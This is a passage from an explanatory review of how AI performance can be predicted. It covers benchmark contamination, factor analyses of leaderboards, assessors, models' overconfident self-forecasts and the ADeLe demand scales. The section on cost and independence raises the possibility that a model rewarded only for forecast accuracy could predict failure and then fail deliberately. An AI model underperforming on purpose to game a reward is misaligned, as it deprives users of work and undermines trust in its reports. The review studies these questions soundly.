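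The other fault was contamination, meaning that tasks or solutions had leaked into training data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised some of the original fixes. Together, the two faults mean that extra points near the top of the scale may reflect memorisation more than programming skill. A skilled model may fail the 82 tasks because its correct solution differs from the one the tests expect, while a model that has memorised the original fix will pass.

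OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In a later post on coding evaluations, it reported that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it had since examined this benchmark too. SWE-bench Pro also draws its tasks from the history of existing software and grades solutions with tests, so it could have the same two faults. The rise may come from better programming, leaked solutions or both, and we can't determine how much each contributed from the pass rate alone.

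### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Audits examine a benchmark's contents. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead adapted Campbell and Fiske's check and applied it to scores from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After excluding eight benchmarks for technical reasons, they tested whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly.

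Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed on how models ranked, but those with different labels agreed about as well. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark was often as close to its rank on knowledge benchmarks as to its rank on other reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they shared a label, particularly those for bias and refusal.

The paper also compared individual answers using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as:

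P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, a 73% chance on one of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from the full table of right and wrong answers. It therefore predicts a higher chance of success on a question that most models answered correctly than on one that most got wrong. A model's average score alone can't distinguish between the two questions.

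Desai and colleagues fitted IRT to each pair of benchmarks in two ways, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted a held-out fifth of the answers. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.011, so a single ability described both almost as well. The gain was 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. It was largest, at 0.062, for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) benchmark. Models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, so these two labels do describe different behaviors.

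Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as claiming to measure the same thing. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-text answers mostly agreed with one another, whatever they claimed to measure. A forecaster may therefore learn little about how a model refuses in conversation from a multiple-choice refusal score alone.

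Some benchmarks may not measure what they are meant to. BBQ was designed to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased one that reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more with those on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues warn that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

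Low agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly designed, because "bias" may cover several different behaviours, and a model can show one without the others. High agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may mean that they measure the same thing, or that stronger models are better at both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing the benchmarks.

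### One general ability or several?

If one general ability explained scores in every domain, a forecaster could estimate it from a few benchmarks and use it to predict a model's score in a domain where the model hadn't been tested. Single-number scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on roughly this assumption. Researchers use factor analysis to investigate whether it holds. This method looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between many tests.

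A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores correlate with that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If they correlate more strongly than that, they share something beyond the general factor.

Suppose many models take two maths tests and two coding tests, and scores correlate at 0.8 between tests of the same subject and 0.6 between tests of different subjects. An eigenvalue measures how much variation one pattern in the scores accounts for, where one unit is the variation in a single test. Here the eigenvalues are 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first pattern is that some models do better than others on everything, and it accounts for three of the four units, or 75% of the variation. The second is that some models are relatively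 better at maths and others at coding, and it accounts for 15%.

Researchers then have to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, so it would keep only one here, even though the difference between maths and coding is real. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

Partly because of such choices, studies of language models have reached very different answers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compares several of them:

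| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | a strong general factor |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | three factors |
| Maimon and colleagues (2026) | 60 | 44 | eight factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | one factor |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A study can find a strong general factor with smaller ones beneath it, and the number of factors it reports depends on its rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a threshold for the total variation explained. With 44 tests and 60 models, chance alone can push eigenvalues above 1, so some of their eight factors may be noise. A larger set of tests can also reveal more narrow factors, such as skill in a single programming language.

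A single factor may be too simple to explain benchmark scores, even where it dominates. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted a one-factor model to the six benchmarks on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The model's error of approximation, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below about 0.08, was 0.134. Allowing five pairs of benchmarks to correlate beyond what the factor explained reduced the error to 0.057, but the paper reports that these extra correlations were hard to interpret.

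A general factor also needn't be a general ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Model size could similarly make scores on different tests correlate, since larger language models tend to do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

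Kearns tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A standard analysis produced a factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared and correlated with model size. Zhu reports that subtracting the scores predicted by size alone reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement but far from all of it. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks it wasn't fitted to better than an earlier method by Ruan and colleagues, which doesn't separate ability from error.

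### Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks

Leaderboards increasingly include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. A company choosing a model for office work would want to know whether these scores provide information that academic benchmark scores don't. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before examining a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

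The snapshot had 421 usable configurations, each a single model at one setting of reasoning effort. Twelve benchmarks had enough coverage, and four of them were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work in a command line), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (tool use). Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and both main tests used these.

For the structural test, Zhu used parallel analysis to check whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. The analysis kept only one factor, so there was no separate economic one. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, far above the 1.79 that random data could produce, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The result was the same after Zhu removed the linear trend in each benchmark over models' release dates.

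Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors and treats the result as exploratory. Even this result is weak evidence for a distinctly economic ability. All four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, but so did a hard coding benchmark and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers. Both loaded more heavily on it than τ²-Bench did.

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One predictor used the mean of the eleven scores as a general index, and another used three factors estimated from them. Zhu also hid each fifth of the configurations in turn and estimated the factors only from the rest, so that the hidden scores couldn't influence the predictor.

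In a ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights, the general index explained 77% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. With each benchmark's scores scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error was 0.037 lower with the factors than with the index (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The error fell on all four benchmarks, though the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

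Both of Zhu's results can be right, because a pattern can improve predictions even if it is too small to count as a factor. In the example of the imaginary maths and coding tests, the mean of the two maths tests and the first coding test explains 57% of the variation in scores on the second coding test. Giving the first coding test more weight than the maths tests raises this to 67%. Yet Kaiser's rule discards the difference between maths and coding, because its eigenvalue is only 0.6. Zhu adds that 96 configurations are enough to detect a modest gain in prediction, but few for the structural test, because small samples of random data produce large eigenvalues.

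The three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average, so the gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special. When Zhu predicted GDPval, the inputs also included the three other economic benchmarks, and the improvement may come partly from them. Zhu didn't run the stricter test of hiding all four at once. For a company choosing a model, the results support looking at separate scores as well as the overall index, but not treating the economic scores as a measure of an independent ability.

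The result also depended on the learner, the method that turns inputs into predictions. Elastic net, another method based on weighted sums, gave almost the same gain as ridge regression. Tree learners divide models into groups with a series of thresholds and base their predictions on the average in each group. For the two tree learners tested, using three factors instead of the general index made predictions worse. Mean squared error rose by 0.23 for a random forest and by 0.18 for gradient boosting, increases several times larger than the gain under ridge regression.

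The reversal probably has more to do with sample size than with the structure of ability. Trees approximate a straight line with steps, and with 96 configurations each step is estimated from few cases. Extra inputs give them more ways to fit noise. Zhu's tree learners were also less accurate than ridge regression when they used only the general index. Still, the plan had not specified a learner, so the positive result depends on a choice Zhu made later. A forecaster who used a random forest on these data would have done better with the general index alone.

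### Why the next models may have different factors

A factor describes how the models in a sample differ from one another. Nobody has located it inside a model, and it can change when the sample changes. For example, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated across all ages but only weakly correlated among ten-year-olds.

In Zhu's data, release date plays a role similar to age. A curve based on date alone explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But the direction makes sense. A general index may separate this year's models from last year's more easily than two models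 from the same month, and buyers usually have to choose between models released around the same time.

Even the way researchers count models affects the result. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, leaving 89 models, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on the same benchmarks and leaderboard.

New training methods can cause larger shifts. Reynolds cites an analysis of four benchmarks by Krakauer (2026), in which the first principal component, which is closely related to a general factor, accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024. That share fell to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One plausible explanation is that earlier models differed mainly in scale, which helps with almost everything, while long reasoning helps much more on some tests than on others. Krakauer calls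 the analysis preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second factor.

Some patterns are more stable. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and in both groups found support for their conclusions about which benchmarks agree with each other. This pattern of agreement can stay roughly the same while the weight of the general factor changes.

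Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it relates to a trait in the same way in every group that takes it. Tests designed for people may not have this property when language models take them. Jung and colleagues (2026) compared how models ranked on human questionnaires with how they ranked on matched behavioural tasks. The rankings didn't correspond, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions.

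To test whether a relation between benchmarks will last, a forecaster can estimate it from older models and check it on newer ones. Zhu's predictive test used a single snapshot and didn't reserve the newest models for this check, so we don't know how well the same factors would predict the economic scores of the next generation of models.

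## Who can predict success: a separate model, the system itself, or people

A model's scores on other benchmarks can help predict its score on a whole test, but someone with a single request needs a forecast for that request. The forecast can come from an assessor (a separate model trained on the system's past results), from the system's own estimate of its chances, or from the person's own judgement. Assessors and self-estimates usually do better than guessing, though often not by much. People's sense of which questions are hard is a good clue to where language models fail, but people make poor use of it.

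### How to build an assessor

Suppose a company wants to know which sums a chatbot will get right. It can build an assessor in four steps:

1. Collect instance-level results. The company gives the chatbot several thousand sums and records whether each answer is right. An overall score isn't enough, because the assessor has to learn how the failures differ from the successes.
2. Choose features. These are facts about each sum that the company knows before the chatbot answers, such as the number of digits.
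3. Train the assessor. A statistical method finds the relation between the features and the results.
4. Test it on held-out cases, meaning sums that played no part in the training.

With logistic regression, the finished assessor might be this formula, where d is the number of digits:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(4 − 0.8d))

The predictor gives the chatbot an 83% chance of getting a three-digit sum right, 50% for a five-digit sum and 8% for an eight-digit sum. It runs without access to the chatbot and takes almost no compute.

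Ordinary text has no obvious equivalent of the number of digits, so researchers often use an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The statistical method can vary too. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and a fine-tuned version of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. Some of their assessors use demand levels, explained in the next section, as features.

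The choice of held-out cases determines what the test can show. If the company holds out a random fifth of its sums, it learns how well the assessor handles more sums of the same kind. To find out whether the assessor also works for multiplication, the company has to test it on multiplication problems.

One assessor can also cover many systems if its features describe the system as well as the question. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes each language model by its results on a small set of reference questions. A generic assessor, trained on the results of earlier models, combines that description with the features of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. A developer then only has to test a new model on the reference questions.

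### Two early studies

Burnell and colleagues' 2022 Animal-AI study was an early use of an assessor. Zhou, Casares and colleagues report that the study's decision-tree program predicted success almost as well from the agent's identity and three features of the task as from every feature. But the features of navigation tasks in a simulator are unusually easy to list.

*Reject Before You Run*, also from 2022, applied the idea to language models. The task was data wrangling, which means putting messy data from text, forms or spreadsheets into a consistent format. The researchers trained a random forest to predict the success of four versions of GPT-3 from features of the request, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the size and design of the model. They compared its forecasts with the models' own confidence:

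| Model | Accuracy | Brier score of self-estimate | Brier score of assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (350 million parameters) | 0.524 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| GPT-3 Babbage (1.3 billion) | 0.580 | 0.116 | 0.141 |
| GPT-3 Curie (6.7 billion) | 0.625 | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | 0.689 | 0.096 | 0.125 |

The self-estimates were slightly better for every model, but a user had to run GPT-3 to get them. With the assessor, a user could reject a request before running GPT-3. By rejecting requests with a predicted chance of success below 1%, the researchers avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

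Out of 1,000 requests, GPT-3 would have answered 552 correctly and failed on 448. The assessor rejects about 206 of the failures and 8 of the successes. GPT-3 then answers 544 of the remaining 786 requests correctly, so the success rate rises from 55.2% to 69.2% and the user pays for 21% fewer runs. About 4% of the rejected requests would have succeeded, so the assessor's lowest forecasts were a little too low.

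Part of the assessor's skill probably came from the number of worked examples. Davinci's accuracy varied widely with that number (standard deviation 0.25). A forecaster who knew only the average accuracy for each number of examples would score roughly 0.15 on Davinci, so the other features added less than the table suggests.

### PredictaBoard

Researchers need shared data to compare assessors, so Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard from the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam described earlier. Each assessor trains on some of the questions and is tested on others. BIG-Bench Hard, a separate benchmark of 5,761 questions, serves as an out-of-distribution test. This test covers only the 38 open models because the necessary results were not available for the three versions of GPT-4o.

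In the paper, each model is paired with twelve simple assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. An assessor may use the model's activations (the numbers its network computes while processing the question) but not the model's answer. The benchmark ranks pairs by their predictably valid region, the share of questions a user can accept at a given error tolerance.

Most of the 492 pairs did about as well as guessing. The best assessors had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15, compared with a Winkler's score of 0 for always forecasting the model's average. Several pairs still had a large predictably valid region at an error tolerance of 20%. The region was far smaller at 10%, and close to zero for every assessor at tolerances below 5%.

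The size of the drop makes sense given that the most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Suppose a user refuses 10 of 100 questions, 8 of which the model would have answered incorrectly. She keeps 73 correct answers out of 90, or 81%, so her 19% error rate is within the 20% tolerance. To reach 95% correct while keeping all 75 correct answers, she would have to refuse 22 of the 25 questions the model gets wrong.

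The score measures a model and an assessor together, so a strong model can make up for a weak assessor. All of the top pairs included a model in the top quarter for accuracy. Finding the best assessor therefore requires AUROC or Winkler's score, which the benchmark also reports. The choice of assessor still mattered, since the accuracy-rejection curve for the same version of GPT-4o varied substantially between assessors.

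The assessor in one of the best pairs had probably learned that GPT-4o tends to fail long legal questions. The questions on which it most underestimated GPT-4o were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. For example, it gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of correctly answering one about a shop owner who took cash across the Canadian border, and GPT-4o got it right. That pattern improves predictions on average but does little to predict the result on any particular legal question.

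### Forecasts before a run and checks after it

Checking a system's output afterward cannot prevent a wasted run or a harmful action, but it uses more information than a forecast made beforehand and can still keep people from using a bad result.

This matters when an agent completes the same task on some attempts but not others. As with the biased coin, chance limits how good a forecast made beforehand can be, but a check afterward may show which attempts failed.

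Developers can estimate this limit by repeating tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines an agent's outcome consistency, C, as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the lowest Brier score that any forecast made beforehand can reach is:

average of p(1 − p) = (1 − C) / 4

An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task has a C of 0.36 and a limit of 0.16. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others has a C of 1 and a limit of 0. With only a few attempts per task, the estimated limit tends to be too low.

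### How a language model estimates its own success

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. If it is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.97, we can treat 97% as its confidence. For longer answers, researchers multiply or average the token probabilities. But these probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so a correct answer in unusual words can get a low probability.

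The alternative is to ask the model for the percent chance that it will succeed. This works even when the company that runs the model doesn't reveal token probabilities, and a user can ask before the model attempts the task.

Training affects how trustworthy either number is. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text under a proper scoring rule, so it scores best when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Later training rewards answers that people prefer, whether or not the model's probabilities stay accurate. Zhou, Casares and colleagues note that language models had been getting better calibrated, but that, as OpenAI showed in 2023, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences significantly degraded their calibration.

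### What current models expect of themselves

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for this experiment because a model that reasons at length could solve the task before giving its forecast.

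They also measured what overconfidence costs. They offered a model nine contracts one at a time, each for a single coding task, and the model could accept or decline. After each contract it accepted, it learned whether it had succeeded. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

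A model should accept a contract if the chance of success is above 50%. If all its estimates are above 50%, it accepts every contract, however well it ranks the tasks. GPT-4.1 made almost no profit because it kept accepting too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, even though it had not got better at ranking the tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came mostly from poor estimates.

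In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts made at different points in longer tasks. Three models from late 2025 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark described earlier. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success before the work began, with read-only access to the code, and again after seeing the finished change. In a variant of the second estimate, the researchers prompted the copy to look for bugs first.

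| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the run | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures. In one case, a copy of the model gave a task a 45% chance of success before the run because the solution depended on a name it couldn't look up. Another copy, after seeing a plausible change to the code, put the chance at 82%, but the change failed. However, 100 tasks are too few to show that earlier forecasts are better. The 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

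Faults in the benchmark may explain some of the errors. If the tests reject a correct solution, as some did in SWE-bench Verified, a confident forecast of success counts as a mistake. But the tests would have to have rejected correct solutions in more than half of GPT-5.2-Codex's failures to explain its 38-point gap.

Looking for bugs reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered the forecasts for successes and failures by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 with a simpler method, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from stated confidence to observed success. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts, though, and with an AUROC of 0.58 the adjusted forecasts were probably all close to the average success rate of 35%. Always forecasting that average would also give a calibration error of about zero.

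Forecasts during a run were no more informative for most models. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed. But Barkan and colleagues found that the confidence of Claude Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified rose as the work went on. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and prompts, and Kaddour and colleagues' prompt told the model to look for signs of confusion. Stated confidence seems to depend heavily on how and when someone asks for it.

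### Better estimates through training and probes

Researchers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give a confidence c at every step of a task. The reward for its confidence was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is 1 minus the Brier score, so the average reward is highest when c equals the agent's true chance of success.

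On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose with training from 0.52 to 0.68 (ALFWorld), from 0.58 to 0.72 (TextWorld) and from 0.46 to 0.85 (WebShop). But a simple predictor using only the number of steps so far and the output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. This may be because successful attempts end sooner, so most late steps belong to failures. After Hathidara removed the effect of these two features, the trained agent's confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

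When the agent trained on its own live attempts, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Its confidence at the first step helped predict which tasks it would fail, but was less useful for telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. This is expected, because the agent has had no feedback from its actions at that point.

Other methods use signals from the agent's run rather than what the model states. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trains a simple model on confidence signals from the entire run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) trains a logistic regression probe on the model's internal activations at the points where the model chooses an action. It tests three small open models on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, nine combinations in all.

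The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. It also beat the method of Zhang and colleagues in eight of the nine combinations. The improvement in Brier score was sometimes small. For the largest model on Python tasks, the probe scored 0.216, while always forecasting the average would have scored 0.25. The probe averages activations over the whole run, so it can give an estimate only after the agent has acted.

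A probe is an assessor in that it is a separate model trained on results, but its inputs are the system's internal activations. Mammen and colleagues describe it as adding no overhead, since the system computes the activations anyway. But customers who use a system only through its developer's interface usually can't see its activations.

### What people expect

People's sense of difficulty can help predict where language models fail. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared how hard people find questions with how several GPT and LLaMA models answered them. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where the model gives no real answer. According to Zhou, Casares and colleagues, human-rated difficulty was a good predictor of the models' performance, but people didn't use it well when they had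 to spot and reject wrong answers.

People who can tell that a question is hard might therefore still accept a wrong answer to it. A fluent answer may distract them from the difficulty, much as the plausible code change seems to have misled the copy of the model that reviewed it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from answers they have seen. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a hard physics problem might trust it with simple arithmetic, as they would a student. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues' summary of the result, people overestimate how well models will do in future, especially for larger models and when mistakes have serious consequences.

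A more accurate model can be worse for people who choose what to ask it. Suppose a user asks only the 50 easiest of 100 questions. A model that gets 80 of the 100 right, with its errors spread evenly, gives her 40 correct answers. A model that gets 60 right, including 49 of the easy ones, gives her 49.

Other studies also suggest that people are poor at predicting when AI will succeed. In an online challenge Nicholas Carlini created in 2024, participants predicted whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly and did only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that explanations written by a language model didn't help people reliably judge whether a statement was correct, even when the model's token probabilities were well calibrated. People may find current models easier to predict because they make fewer simple mistakes, or harder to predict because the remaining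 mistakes are more difficult to spot.

People are not always much better than language models at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues (2025) in which people and language models predicted how well they would do at trivia and at interpreting drawings. The models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as the people's.

### Cost, independence and unfamiliar tasks

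An assessor takes the most work at the start, because someone has to run the system on many cases and grade the results. After that, each forecast from a small classifier costs very little. A self-estimate needs no training data but requires running the system each time. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, an ordinary check of a finished code change cost $0.23 and a search for bugs cost $0.52. People need no set-up, but they are too slow to judge every request to a busy service.

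Assessors are also more independent of the system. A model that misunderstands a task may misjudge its chances of success for the same reason. If training rewarded only forecast accuracy, the model could also improve its forecasts by predicting failure and then failing. Hathidara rewarded task success as well, and reports that the agent's task performance did not decline.

A language model from a different company may make the same errors in predicting success as the system itself. When the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study predicted success or failure before the work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Each model was also overconfident about changes written by the others. An assessor is trained on recorded outcomes, so it can correct for overconfidence, but it needs new data when the developer updates the system.

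Assessors do worse on unfamiliar tasks. *100 instances is all you need* reports that the predictive power of every assessor it tested fell significantly out of distribution. On PredictaBoard, assessors trained on MMLU-Pro did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, particularly in calibration. The best pairs of model and assessor on one benchmark were also not the best on the other, so a user can't choose an assessor for new tasks just by its record on old ones.

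A system can estimate its own chance of success on any task, but the estimate may not be accurate. In a 2022 study cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. The estimates were satisfactory on familiar tasks but less reliable on new ones. The human errors that Vafa and colleagues studied also arise when people extend their experience from one task to another.

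No study described here compares an assessor, a model's self-estimates and people on the same unfamiliar tasks, so we don't know which would predict best. A company moving to a new kind of task can grade a small sample of its own cases and use Platt scaling to recalibrate its forecasts. This corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall, but it can't improve a ranking that relies on the wrong features. An assessor that has learned which school subjects a model does badly in has little information for predicting whether the model can book a flight. It would need features that mean the same thing for both kinds of task, such as the number of reasoning steps required.

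## Scales of task demands and system abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed ADeLe (annotated demand levels) to give assessors features that carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The method rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, then uses a model's answers to estimate the model's ability on each scale. On unfamiliar benchmarks, an assessor trained on these ratings predicted success better than two assessors trained on the text of the questions. For reasoning models, though, it ranked the questions on those benchmarks little better than a single rating of overall difficulty did.

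### The scales

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, five cover knowledge, and two cover other things that make a question hard. A separate measure, unguessability, records how hard it is to get the right answer by luck.

| Group | Scale | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Attention and scan | finding specific elements in a body of information |
| | Verbal comprehension | understanding text and ideas |
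| | Verbal expression | producing text and ideas |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | forming new concepts and reasoning by analogy |
| | Identifying relevant information | working out what helps to solve the task |
| | Critical thinking processes | monitoring several lines of thought |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | recognising the limits of one's knowledge |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | reasoning about what others believe, want and feel |
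| | Logical reasoning | applying rules to premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | understanding how objects relate and interact in space |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | medicine, law, business, engineering |
| | Everyday knowledge | what most people in a society pick up from daily life |
| | Formal sciences | mathematics, logic, computer science |
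| | Natural sciences | physics, chemistry, biology |
| | Social sciences and humanities | history, psychology, literature |
| Other | Atypicality | how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere |
| | Volume | how long a competent person needs to complete it |
| | Unguessability (0 to 100) | the percentage chance that a guess is wrong |

The last three scales deal with common ways a benchmark score can mislead. A low atypicality rating means that a model may have memorised the answer. Volume covers questions that are hard only because they combine many easy parts. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will correctly answer a question that requires ten such additions about 60% of the time, even though the arithmetic is no harder. Unguessability is 75 for a question with four options and close to 100 for a good open-ended one.

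### What the levels mean

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric, a written guide that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example questions for each level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

To make a level mean the same thing on every scale, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb: about one person in 10^(l − 1) can correctly answer a question at level l. That is one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. More exactly, a question's level is the lowest l for which a random group of 10^l people would include someone who gets it right at least 95% of the time. (The preprint has "highest", but every larger group would also pass.)

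One of the preprint's examples doesn't fit this rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The preprint suggests that this may be level 4 for social cognition, which should mean that one person in a thousand can answer, but most five-year-olds can. Level 4 for social cognition may therefore not be comparable to level 4 for chemistry.

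### Who assigns the levels

Having people rate every question on every scale would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o. For each scale, they gave it the rubric and the question, and it reasoned step by step before assigning a whole number from 0 to 5. It gave one question, about a 58-year-old man, a 5 for applied sciences (the scale that includes medicine), a 4 for natural sciences, a 3 for logical reasoning and a 0 for social cognition.

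To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three authors rating each question. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating. They then compared GPT-4o's ratings with this consensus using the r_WG index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for ratings that vary as much as random ones. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

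GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural sciences. The human raters' agreement with each other before their discussion was 0.83. These are good results, but the index stays high even when ratings differ slightly. By the usual formula, two ratings that differ by one level on a six-level scale score 0.83, so an average of 0.86 is compatible with many one-level disagreements, each representing a tenfold difference in how many people can answer.

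### The battery

The rated questions form the ADeLe battery, which contains 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues took most of the benchmarks from papers at six AI conferences in 2024. They included only benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75% and whose answers a program could check. This excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones.

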